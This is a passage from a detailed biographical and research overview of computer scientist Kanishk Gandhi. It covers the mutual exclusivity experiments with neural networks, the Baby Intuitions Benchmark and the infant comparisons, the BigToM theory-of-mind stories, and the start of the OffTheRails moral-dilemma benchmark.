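# Kanishk Gandhi: education, research and career

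## From electrical engineering to the study of how children learn (to 2020)

Kanishk Gandhi is a computer scientist who compares how machines and people learn, reason and understand others. Gandhi was first author of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), a set of animated videos that tests what infants and machines expect of other agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Gandhi's later papers mostly concern language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks in words. Some of these papers deal with alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the goals and norms people want it to follow. In August 2026, Stanford University's *Kanishk Gandhi* page listed Gandhi as a postdoctoral scholar in computer science.

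Gandhi's older homepage lists a B.Tech. in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur in 2018 and an M.S. in electrical and computer engineering from New York University (NYU) in 2020. Both this page and the newer one name PathAI, a company that applies machine learning to pathology, but neither gives dates or a role. On the newer page, Gandhi expresses an interest in "building machines that understand people".

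At NYU, Gandhi worked with Brenden Lake, of the Center for Data Science and the psychology department, and with the psychologist Moira Dillon. Gandhi's older homepage lists the position as "research scientist", but a February 2023 NYU press release lists it as "research assistant at the time of the study". The Association of American Universities republished the release as *Infants Outperform AI in "Commonsense Psychology"*.

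The older homepage also has an early statement of what Gandhi wanted to find out, which begins, "How do children learn new concepts from a few examples?" Gandhi also wonders why an algorithm that has seen millions of minutes of video still misses basic properties of objects, and how infants of perhaps 15 months understand that other people's desires and beliefs can differ from their own. That last ability is part of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their actions from it. Theory of mind became the subject of much of Gandhi's later work, including the doctorate at Stanford that followed NYU. Gandhi's first paper was about learning from a few examples. The *Kanishk Gandhi* page on dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists nothing earlier than the paper's 2019 preprint, which Gandhi and Lake revised for the NeurIPS machine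 learning conference in 2020.

### The child's guess about a new word

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that turns an input into an output. The connections have adjustable strengths, called weights, which change during training. To train a spam filter, an example from Scientific American, engineers run the network on a huge number of e-mails already labelled "spam" or "genuine". After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable. Many different rules fit the same examples but classify new e-mails differently. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of these rules over others.

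In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, Gandhi and Lake (2019) estimate that children learn about ten new words a day from the age of one to the end of high school, often with several objects in view and nobody pointing at the right one. To do this, children must have strong inductive biases about words. For example, if a child who knows the word "cup" sees a cup and an unfamiliar gadget, and an adult says "Show me the dax," the child will tend to pick the gadget, even though "dax" could be another word for cup. In 1988, the psychologists Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel described this tendency to assume that an object has only one name, which they called mutual exclusivity.

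Their subjects were three years old. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children's novel word learning* recounts that when the children could choose only a familiar object, they tended to resist a second name for it and to take the new word for one of its parts or attributes. Gandhi stated the assumption more strictly to Digital Trends, in *A learning bias found in kids could help make A.I. technology better*: "if an object has one name, it cannot have another". The paper calls it a preference, which children must eventually override to learn that the same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and a mammal.

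### Turning the habit into a score

Gandhi and Lake simplified the situation. They paired 100 words with 100 objects at random, one word to one object, and represented each word as a single input unit and each object as a single output unit. They trained the network on 90 of the pairs. They then gave it one of the ten words it had never seen, the equivalent of "dax", and measured the probability it assigned to each of the 100 objects.

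No learner could know which of the ten remaining objects was the dax. But a learner that had noticed the one-to-one pattern should bet on those ten and leave the other 90 alone. So the score adds up the probability that falls on any of the unnamed objects, and averages it over the unseen words:

ME score = (1/10) × Σ over new words x of Σ over unnamed objects y of P(y | x)

An ideal learner scores 1. A network that spreads its probability evenly, as an untrained one roughly does, scores 10/100, or 0.1. The score can also be applied to the child's choice between two objects by comparing only the outputs for those two. A network that gave the cup 0.3 and the gadget 0.001 would favour the cup by 300 to 1.

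Gandhi and Lake ran more than 400 networks through this test, varying the size of the internal layers, the type of unit, the training algorithm and its step size, and the usual methods of preventing overfitting. None scored near 1. Almost all began neutral and then got worse as they learned the 90 pairs, until they assigned most or all of the probability to familiar objects; one representative network ended at 0.01. The exception was a network with a penalty for overconfidence, which stayed at the untrained level but gave less certain answers about the words it had learned. In informal trials, training on more data, even thousands of one-to-one pairs, made no difference.

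They also tried sequence-to-sequence networks, which convert one string of symbols into another and were then common in machine translation. This test used 20 pairs, ten of them for training, in 1,000 sequences of one to five words. The networks learned the training set perfectly, but their score on new words fell to zero within a few training iterations.

### Why training pushes the other way

Ordinary training produces this result. The network gives every object k a raw score z_k and converts these scores into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which must sum to 1. Training minimises −log p_t, where t is the right object for the current word. The slope of that loss with respect to z_k is p_k for every wrong object and p_t − 1 for the right one, so each step raises the right object's score and lowers all the others. Training raises a familiar object's score for one of the 90 training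 words and lowers it for the other 89, but lowers an unnamed object's score for all 90. Gandhi and Lake point out that the best activation for an unused output is zero, since anything more takes probability away from the correct answer. They suspect that the same holds for any classifier that learns by maximising likelihood, including decision trees.

The result can be seen as a clear example of inductive bias. The 90 examples fit the rule "each word has its own object" and the rule "the answer is always one of these 90 objects" equally well. Children seem to prefer the first rule, while standard training leads to the second.

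In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) raise a reservation about other models that take written words as input. If a word never appears in training, its internal representation stays at its random starting value, so the test compares a trained representation with a random one rather than a familiar word with a new one. The reservation also applies to Gandhi and Lake's design, because their input units have the same property. A child who hears "dax", by contrast, hears something that resembles other words.

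### Whether the bias would be useful

In the second half of the paper, Gandhi and Lake tried to estimate whether the missing bias would help. They imagined a learner that goes through its data once and may meet new categories at any time, and measured how often new inputs go with new outputs.

For translation, they used three standard datasets pairing English with Vietnamese, German and Czech. They computed the probability that a target sentence contains a word new to the learner, given that the source sentence also contains one. From English to German, this probability stayed above 0.9 for about the first 4,000 sentences and above 0.5 until about 37,000. It is a rough proxy, because the two new words may not be translations of each other, and most sentences early in any text contain something new. The paper also compares it with the overall rate of new target words, and the conditional probability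 was always higher.

For images, they used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, and ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with some classes much more frequent than others. They counted how many images it took for the chance of meeting a new class to fall below a given level, and how many it took for the probability the classifier assigned to unseen classes to fall below that level.

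| Images seen before the probability falls below | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot: real chance of a new class | 24,304 | 99,248 | 160,608 |
| Omniglot: classifier's probability | 2,144 | 22,912 | 43,328 |
| ImageNet: real chance of a new class | 1,280 | 8,448 | 111,872 |
| ImageNet: classifier's probability | 2,048 | 3,072 | 8,960 |

Except at the 0.2 level on ImageNet, the classifiers stopped assigning much probability to new classes long before those classes stopped appearing. When the experimenters used the knowledge that an image belonged to a new class to raise an Omniglot network's raw scores for all unseen classes, the network's loss on those images fell. This shows a benefit only for a system that can already recognise novelty, which is much of the difficulty.

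Gandhi and Lake accepted that networks can show mutual exclusivity, citing work by Lake in which a network made the inference after explicit training on such tasks. They called it an open challenge to find a general method that would let a network determine from its data how far to rely on the bias and would speed up later learning.

### What later work found

Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) soon responded to the 2019 preprint in *Deep daxes*, showing that the bias appears when words have to compete for objects. They tested scenes with one new object and two familiar ones, where guessing would score 0.33. A network scored 0.37 when training made only objects compete for words, and 0.87 when words also competed for objects. Without changing the training, they could also raise the 0.37 to 0.80 by picking the object for which the new word was the most likely label. This amounts to reasoning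 that a speaker who meant the cup would have said "cup". The new items had appeared during training as examples of what does not match, which gave the networks some help.

In *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) built the bias into the loss for tasks closer to ordinary language processing. They changed one word of a training input and penalised the network for still producing the old output. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.6% on COGS, a test of turning sentences into logical forms. On one version of SCAN, a test of turning commands into action sequences, an older type of network improved from 13.5% to 38.7%. This is the sort of practical gain Gandhi and Lake had found missing, though the penalty did not help a network that scored 3.5% without it on another SCAN test.

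Given the 2020 result, I would be more surprised by a network that acquired the bias without such help.

Nortje and colleagues found a mutual exclusivity bias, a tendency to match new words with new objects, in a network that learned to match spoken words with photographs. The network was trained on 13 familiar classes and tested on 20 new ones. Given a new spoken word, it chose the new object over a familiar one 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneată, Nortje and colleagues (2025) raised this to between 66% and 68% with a better network. They also found that the bias was usually, though not always, weaker in networks that learned two languages.

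These networks have no output unit reserved for each object, so training has no such unit to drive to zero. Instead, they place sounds and pictures in a shared space and pull matching pairs together. Training separates the familiar classes into tight clusters, and new sounds and new pictures both tend to land between them, closer to each other than to anything familiar. The 2020 finding therefore depends on the kind of network and training, which Gandhi and Lake allow for by using the word "vanilla" in their summary.

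Results for large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, are mixed. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) adapted Gandhi and Lake's score to a scale from −1 to 1 and asked models to locate the "dax" in rendered rooms. With one familiar and one new object, the best model, CogVLM, scored 0.472, and three of the six scored below zero. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −0.063, but this figure is based on few answers because the model marked no object in nearly 90% of cases. With a second familiar object, CogVLM's score fell to 0.050. Part of this drop comes from the scale, on which random choice scores 0 with two objects and −0.33 with three.

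In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the bias by telling five models that an object had a made-up name and checking whether they used it. All five used the name least for familiar objects, such as a chair, and most for objects invented for the study. This resembles a child's reluctance to rename a cup, but the models did not have to work out what a new word referred to, which was the task in 2020. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and neither gives a figure for the strongest current systems.

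Text alone seems to produce the opposite tendency, at least on a small scale. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 small language models on transcripts of adults talking to children. After "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a", mutual exclusivity predicts a lower probability for "ball". Instead, naming the object made its name more likely to recur in 85% to 100% of test items, depending on the model's size and training. Cacioli argues that a learner may need objects to attach words to before mutual exclusivity can appear. The paper mistakenly lists Gandhi and Lake among the positive findings. Their networks had objects to choose from and still failed to show the bias, so objects cannot be enough.

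Gabor Brody, Roman Feiman and Athulya Aravind have also challenged the account of children, in experiments with 106 two-year-olds described in MIT's *Your child, the sophisticated language learner* (2024). A cartoon fox named one of two objects and then asked for another by a new word. When the fox stressed the new word, children took it to mean the unnamed object 87% of the time. Without the stress, they took it to mean the object that already had a name 71% of the time. The researchers conclude that children have no built-in bias and respond to contrast in the speaker's voice. Children's tendency to match a new word to an unnamed object is not in doubt. Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne found it in both monolingual and bilingual three-year-olds in *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (2025). If Brody and colleagues are right, Gandhi and Lake's networks lacked a cue that children get from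 speech, and the comparison with children is less direct than it looked in 2020. This would not affect Gandhi and Lake's case that a learner should expect new categories, which rests on the translation and image data.

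## The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (2021 to 2023)

In the mutual exclusivity paper, Gandhi and Lake compared their networks with children whom other researchers had tested on different materials. Gandhi's next project at NYU made it possible to test infants and machines on the same videos. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), with Gandhi as first author alongside the psychologist Gala Stojnić, Lake and Dillon, focuses on one part of theory of mind, understanding what other agents intend, and leaves out understanding what they see or believe.

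BIB relies on violation of expectation, a method that shows a viewer an expected and an unexpected event and measures which is more surprising. Infants cannot answer questions, but they tend to look longer at things that surprise them. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left and ignored a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though it had reached left before. They seem to have expected the hand to keep reaching for the ball.

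### The tasks

BIB replaces hands and toys with simple shapes that move around a grid, seen from above. Each episode begins with eight familiarisation videos, in which an agent behaves consistently. A test video follows, with two alternative endings. The 2021 paper has five tasks of 1,000 episodes each:

- Preference: an agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, in about the same place. The objects then swap places. The agent should follow the object, so a trip to the old place is the surprising ending.
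- Multi-agent: an agent keeps choosing one object over another. Then either this agent or a newcomer goes to the other object. Only the familiar agent's change of mind should surprise the viewer, who knows nothing about the newcomer's tastes.
- Inaccessible goal: an agent with an established favourite goes to the other object. This should be surprising if the favourite is within reach, but not if walls now surround it.
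- Efficient action: an agent takes the shortest path around a barrier. The barrier then moves or disappears, which makes a detour surprising. In one version the detour repeats the old path, and in another it takes the same time as the efficient path. A third version adds an "irrational" agent that made needless detours from the start, so another one should be less surprising.
- Instrumental action: an agent fetches a key and puts it in a lock, which removes a green barrier around an object. Fetching the key again makes sense only if a barrier still blocks the object. The three versions have no barrier, a barrier that is out of the way, or one that blocks the object.

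The later infant study counts six tasks because it treats the irrational agent separately.

To see how a machine gets a score, suppose that the first frame of a Preference episode shows a brown agent, a grey object on the left and a green object on the right. In all eight familiarisation videos, the agent goes to the grey object. One of the models, a video network, samples three frames a second and shrinks each to 64 by 64 pixels. It condenses each video into 16 numbers and averages them over the eight videos to get a description of the agent. The grey object then appears on the right. From the description and the current frame, the network predicts the next frame, and its error at frame t is the average squared difference over all N pixel values:

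e_t = (1/N) × Σ (predicted value − actual value)²

The "surprise" of an ending is its largest e_t. If this is 0.004 when the agent goes right to the grey object and 0.006 when it goes left to the green one, the network gets the pair right. Accuracy is the share of pairs the network gets right, so guessing would score 50%. A network that had learned only "this agent goes left" would score close to zero. One that always predicted a move to the nearer object would score about 50%, because the designers made sure the agent's preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther.

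### How the first networks did

Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings, in four simpler tasks. In 10,000 episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in another 10,000 it chooses between two objects right beside it. In 4,000, a new agent replaces the first partway through, with only one object present, and in the last 4,000 the agent itself starts behind the green barrier. To pass the Preference task, a network therefore has to combine what it learned about crossing the grid with what it learned about choosing.

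The models borrowed from ToMnet, a 2018 network that infers an agent's character from its past behaviour. Besides the video network, Gandhi and colleagues tested two behaviour-cloning networks, which predict the agent's next movement instead of the next frame. BC-MLP encodes moments from the familiarisation videos separately, while BC-RNN reads them in order. A fourth model used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour and a score for each action. It did about as well as behaviour cloning, so they left it out of their results:

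| Accuracy in % (chance is 50) | Video network | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient: old path | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient: equal time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
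| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

The networks were very good at predicting short paths, but poor at almost everything that depended on the agent's history. On the Preference task, BC-RNN and the video network predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object about 70% of the time. BC-MLP did worse than chance because it had learned where the preferred object was rather than which object it was. On the instrumental task, the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to the object, which works well only when nothing is in the way.

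Gandhi and colleagues suggest that differences between training and test caused several of these failures. The training videos are short because the objects are near the agent, so the networks may have struggled to extract a preference from longer videos. The barrier surrounds the agent in training but the object in the test. In the appendix to the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) preprint, they add that the networks saw relatively few examples of agents moving to the key.

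One could object that this gap makes BIB a test of the training set as much as of the network. The gap is deliberate, since the designers wanted to know whether a learner could recombine what it had learned, and they allowed extra training data. But an 11-month-old has watched people for 11 months, while these networks saw only the cartoons. I think the 2021 scores are evidence about these networks with this training, but only weak evidence about what networks can learn in general.

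### The same videos, shown to infants

The 2021 paper left a full comparison with infants for later, though a workshop version by Gandhi and colleagues already mentions tests of 11-month-olds. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues published the full comparison in 2023 in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. Gandhi, by then at Stanford, was second author and helped conceive the study, prepared data with Stojnić and Shannon Yasuda, and analysed data with Yasuda. Dillon wrote the first draft.

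The infants watched at home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their eyes closed. An experimenter who did not know which video was playing recorded how long the infants looked. Each video froze on its last frame until the infant looked away for two seconds or a minute had passed.

In the first experiment, 26 infants did one or both of two tasks. They looked longer when the agent abandoned its usual object (p = 0.040) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.016). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if infants had no tendency to look longer at either ending.

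The second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, used all six tasks and 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task. Both earlier results held up, with p = 0.049 for the abandoned object and p = 0.008 for the detour. The other four tasks gave no clear result:

- In the multi-agent task, infants looked somewhat longer at the supposedly expected ending (p = 0.071). This was the only video with a newcomer, who may have attracted attention simply by being new.
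- In the inaccessible-goal task, there was almost no difference (p = 0.891). The walls had moved since the familiarisation videos, and infants may have taken the scene for a different place.
- The irrational agent's later detour did not clearly surprise them (p = 0.119).
- In the instrumental task, there was again almost no difference (p = 0.853). Infants had no experience with this sort of key and may not have understood what it did.

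Stojnić and colleagues trained each of the three networks five times and compared them with the infants. Infants expected the agent to pursue an object, while BC-MLP predicted that it would return to the old location and the other two networks made no consistent prediction. The networks matched the infants on the efficient-agent task, and their predictions favored the short path even more strongly. On the instrumental task, the networks appeared to do better than infants, but their success did not extend to barriers that blocked the object.

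The paper also reports that infants, unlike the networks, expected even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient. The evidence is thin because infants' reaction to the inefficient agent was not significant by itself. The paper relies instead on the lack of a significant difference between this reaction and their reaction to the efficient agent (p = 0.484), but a study of this size could easily miss such a difference.

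NYU's press release and The Sector's *Infants outperform AI when it comes to motivations of others* both presented the result as a win for infants. This is fair for the Preference task but too broad for BIB as a whole, because infants showed a clear expectation in two of the six tasks and the networks passed one of those two.

### Is looking time the same thing as prediction error?

The comparison treats an infant's looking time and a network's error as two measures of surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind similar tests with physics videos, which is that a model whose predictions capture how the world works should make smaller errors on plausible videos than on implausible ones. But infants also look at what is new, as the multi-agent task suggests, and pixel errors also grow when a scene is hard to draw. The video network's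 accuracy on the old-path test was 99.2% with the 2D videos but 66.3% with 3D versions. Gandhi and colleagues attributed the generally lower 3D scores to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth.

The overall comparison in the 2023 paper has a related problem. Stojnić and colleagues converted the infants' looking times and the networks' errors to standard deviations, then calculated a typical distance between the infants and each network. It was 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. A hypothetical model that showed no surprise at anything came closer than any of them, at 0.143, partly because the infants' own differences were so small. A network that gave a much stronger version of the infants' correct response would also count as unlike them.

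### Attempts to solve BIB

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built the relevant assumptions into their model, HBToM. In this model, every agent has a probability of choosing each object and a degree of efficiency β. It chooses a goal and then takes action a in situation s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

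where Q is minus the cost of reaching the goal by way of that action. An agent with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a very high β always takes the cheapest path. HBToM uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the agent's movements to its preferences and efficiency.

For example, suppose the model starts with a prior equivalent to having seen the agent choose each object once. After the agent chooses the grey object eight times, the model gives grey a probability of (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 0.9 for the next trial. That probability then rises to 1 if the agent goes to grey, a change of 0.1, or falls to 0 if it goes to green, a change of 0.9. HBToM counts the larger change as more surprising. It also measures changes in the estimate of β and movements that the model cannot explain, and combines all three into a plausibility rating. To handle blocked goals, it removes unreachable objects from the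 agent's options.

HBToM scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every task. It read the positions of agents, objects and walls directly instead of extracting them from the video, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned its plausibility ratings on synthetic examples. They report that a variant that first converts 3D observations into symbols performed similarly. I still consider this a solution to the reasoning problem, though it doesn't explain how a learner could acquire these assumptions.

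Other researchers continued to use networks that learn from BIB's training set. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold (2023) used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. It was the first of these networks to do well on the Preference task. But it often predicted that the key would vanish on the agent's first step, before the agent had reached it. This prediction had been correct in training, where the key is always next to the agent.

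Their results also depended on how they measured surprise. Gandhi and colleagues had used the worst-predicted frame because averages gave lower scores. For the transformer, averaging over the whole video worked better on most tasks and raised the overall instrumental score from 84.7% to 92.6%.

*Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, which uses the data files that come with the videos to turn each frame into a graph of items and their spatial relations. IRENE scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task, where no earlier learned model had beaten chance. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can link preferences to particular agents. I am less sure, because it remained at chance on the Preference task. A version that kept only relations between neighbouring items scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task but 31.7% on the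 old-path test, so a model can score high on the multi-agent task without representing the scene well.

IRENE's results also give some support to the objection about training data. Training it only on single-object videos, with no keys or locks, raised its overall instrumental score by 15.8 percentage points. A network that has not learned about barriers predicts a direct path to the object, which is correct in two of the three versions.

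Lake and Dillon's group added another transformer in 2024. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained it on BIB's videos and a new set of their own. Gandhi was not an author. The table shows the later results on BIB, with the worst-frame measure for Hein and Diepold's transformer and IRENE:

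| Accuracy in % (chance is 50) | HBToM | Hein and Diepold | IRENE | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficient: old path | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| Efficient: equal time | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
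| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Instrumental: barrier out of the way | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with HBToM because HBToM makes strong assumptions and its makers tuned its ratings on data similar to the test. Li and colleagues add that such models may do poorly in real situations that do not fit their built-in assumptions.

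### The successor, and current models

Li and colleagues' own benchmark has eight new tasks about interacting agents. Two concern beliefs, which BIB had left out and which Gandhi had meanwhile studied using the written stories in BigToM. In the false-belief task, one agent is away when another moves its goal to a different room. The first agent should return to the room where it last saw the goal. In the true-belief task, the first agent watches the move and should go to the new room. The transformer scored 2.4% on false belief and 97.5% on true belief, so it almost always predicted that the agent would go where the goal really was. On the other six tasks, which deal with imitation, helping, hindering and the difference between agents and objects, it scored between 38.6% and 60.7%.

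All the learned models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and they are small. Hein and Diepold's has about 772,000 adjustable parameters. There seem to be no published BIB scores for the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers have tested such models in other ways. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) cites BIB but uses its own belief tasks, and *CoMMET* (2026) asks models several rounds of questions about illustrated stories. A model that answers in words could compare BIB's two endings directly, but this would measure surprise differently from the 2021 method.

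## Social reasoning and alignment in Noah Goodman's lab (2021 to 2024)

After finishing the master's degree in 2020, Gandhi moved from New York to the Bay Area and started a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. Gandhi's older homepage mentions the move but not the year. The earliest paper with a Stanford advisor in ML Anthology's list of Gandhi's publications is from 2022, so Gandhi had probably started the doctorate by then.

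Gandhi's main advisor was Noah Goodman, a professor of psychology and computer science who runs Stanford's Computation and Cognition Lab. Goodman combines behavioural experiments with formal methods from statistics and machine learning, and in 2024 took a second post at Google DeepMind to work on AI safety and language models, according to *Noah Goodman*, a biography on the site of the AI safety organisation LawZero. Gandhi's newer homepage also lists as advisors Dorsa Sadigh, who co-authored the 2022 paper on machines that learn by imitating several people, and Tobias Gerstenberg, who studies how people judge causes and responsibility. On the lab's site, CoCoLab, Gandhi expresses an interest in machines that "interact with, learn from and communicate with others".

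Gandhi's closest collaborator on alignment was Jan-Philipp Fränken, who has a doctorate in psychology from Edinburgh. Fränken's CV lists a postdoc at Stanford from March 2023 to November 2024, with Goodman and Gerstenberg as advisors, and a job at Google DeepMind since January 2025. In May 2026, Fränken's homepage still listed the DeepMind job, working on reinforcement learning for the Gemini models.

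### BigToM

BIB did not test reasoning about what agents believe. The classic test of this is a false-belief story like the one in Li and colleagues' videos. Anne moves Sally's toy from a basket to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests, but Tomer Ullman showed that they failed after trivial changes to the stories. There were few stories, and similar ones could have been in the models' training data. Crowd workers had written larger collections, but their stories were often ambiguous.

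In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues wanted to produce many stories with the controls of a psychology experiment. Gandhi is first author, with Fränken credited as an equal contributor. They began with a causal template in which what an agent perceives leads to a belief, and the belief and a desire together lead to an action. An event then changes the world, and the agent either notices it or does not.

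GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, writing one sentence for each part. In one story, Mei is a pearl diver who wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother. Mei spots a promising oyster and believes that it contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. GPT-4 also wrote sentences for Mei noticing or not noticing this, and for what Mei would do in either case. Gandhi and colleagues then combined the sentences into different stories, leaving out whatever the reader had to infer:

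| Question | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief: what does Mei believe? | Mei notices the octopus. Answer: the oyster is empty. | Mei does not notice. Answer: it contains a pearl. |
| Forward action: what will Mei do? | Mei notices the octopus. Answer: search for another oyster. | Mei does not notice. Answer: dive for this one. |
| Backward belief: what does Mei believe? | Mei searches for another oyster. Answer: this one is empty. | Mei dives for this one. Answer: it contains a pearl. |

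The questions get harder as the reader has to fill in more of the template:

- Forward belief: P(belief | percept)
- Forward action: Σ over beliefs of P(action | desire, belief) × P(belief | percept)
- Backward belief: proportional to P(action | desire, belief) × Σ over percepts of P(belief | percept) × P(percept)

In the backward case, the reader does not know whether Mei saw the octopus and has to work back from what Mei did.

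Each of the six stories comes with or without the sentence stating Mei's initial belief. Each also has a control version in which a harmless event, such as a passing school of fish, replaces the octopus. That makes 24 conditions. In a 25th, the only question is about the initial belief. The 25 conditions contain 5,000 test items in total.

Two authors checked 100 of the templates and judged that 92% and 96% followed the intended structure. They also recruited 200 people to rate a sample of stories for clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity. BigToM's stories scored 1.15 points higher on average than those in SocialIQa, a crowd-sourced collection, and 0.26 points higher than stories written by researchers.

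### What the scores show

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both the true-belief and the false-belief version correctly, so guessing would score about 25%. These are the results when the story states the initial belief and the prompt has no worked example:

| Pairs correct, in % | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 41 | 46 | 34 |
| text-davinci-003 | 25 | 29 | 9 |
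| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59 | 42 | 15 |
| Claude 2 | 52 | 47 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 90 | 40 |

GPT-3.5's results show why the pairs matter. On forward belief, it was right in 95% of false-belief stories but only 35% of true-belief ones, because it mostly repeated the belief stated at the start. When the stories left out that initial belief, its true-belief score rose to 81%. On forward action, it was right in 97% of true-belief stories but only 22% of false-belief ones, where it usually predicted that agents would act on facts they could not know.

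Twenty people also answered the questions. On the backward belief questions, they were right 82% of the time for true beliefs and 72% for false ones, compared with 62% and 77% for GPT-4. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's pattern resembles the human one but is less reliable. However, the people had seen an example first. When GPT-4 was given a worked example that included the reasoning, it scored 81% and 85%. Gandhi and colleagues caution that a model can get most items right by copying the example's reasoning.

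GPT-4 came first on a test it had written, which could have given it an advantage. Gandhi and colleagues argue that writing plausible facts one at a time is different from inferring the missing ones. They also had Claude 2 fill in 30 story templates. GPT-4 scored 85.8% on Claude 2's stories and 86.1% on its own, while Claude 2 scored 67.5% on its own stories and 70.8% on GPT-4's. Writing the test therefore probably doesn't give a model a large advantage, though 30 templates are too few to rule out a small one.

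The fixed template is a more serious limitation. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are similar in form, and estimate that about 3% of items contain common-sense errors. The content is more varied, and GPT-4 counted 154 kinds of things that change and 76 causes of change. But some of the answers are questionable. In one example, a neighbour swaps Azola's parcel, which contains a book, for one containing a scarf. Azola then retrieves the original parcel "with the book", yet the official answer is that Azola believes the parcel contains a scarf.

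BigToM also avoids the problem that Ullman's altered stories exposed, because its forward questions state what the character can see. In a later set of stories by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, Mark finds a transparent bottle of beer labelled "orange juice", and models often missed that he could see the beer. Gandhi and colleagues reply that GPT-4 succeeds when told that Mark can see through the bottle, so they consider this a failure of perception, not theory of mind. This defines theory of mind narrowly, since people must usually work out for themselves what someone else can see.

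All the models in the table date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 was already near the maximum on forward questions, so those questions could hardly distinguish between the much stronger models of 2026. The backward questions leave more room for improvement, but people's disagreement with the official answers makes it unclear what a perfect score would mean.

### Moral dilemmas from a template

Gandhi and colleagues had suggested using causal templates for other subjects, including morality and emotion. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, took up morality. Fränken led the work. Their benchmark, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios and varies three factors that philosophers and psychologists have long discussed:

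- The harm is either a means to a good outcome or a side effect.
- The harm is either evitable, so that it depends on the agent's choice, or inevitable.
- The agent either causes the harm or fails to prevent someone else from causing it.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park. This will improve its facilities, but residents will temporarily lose the use of it. The table shows four versions of the scenario, each written once with the loss as a means to the improvement and once with it as a side effect, making eight conditions.

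| | Evitable | Inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Noor acts | Noor renovates the park, which would otherwise stay open. | Noor renovates the park, but a city mandate would have closed it anyway. |
| Noor fails to act | Noor lets a colleague renovate the park, which would otherwise stay open. | Noor lets a colleague renovate the park, but it would have closed anyway. |

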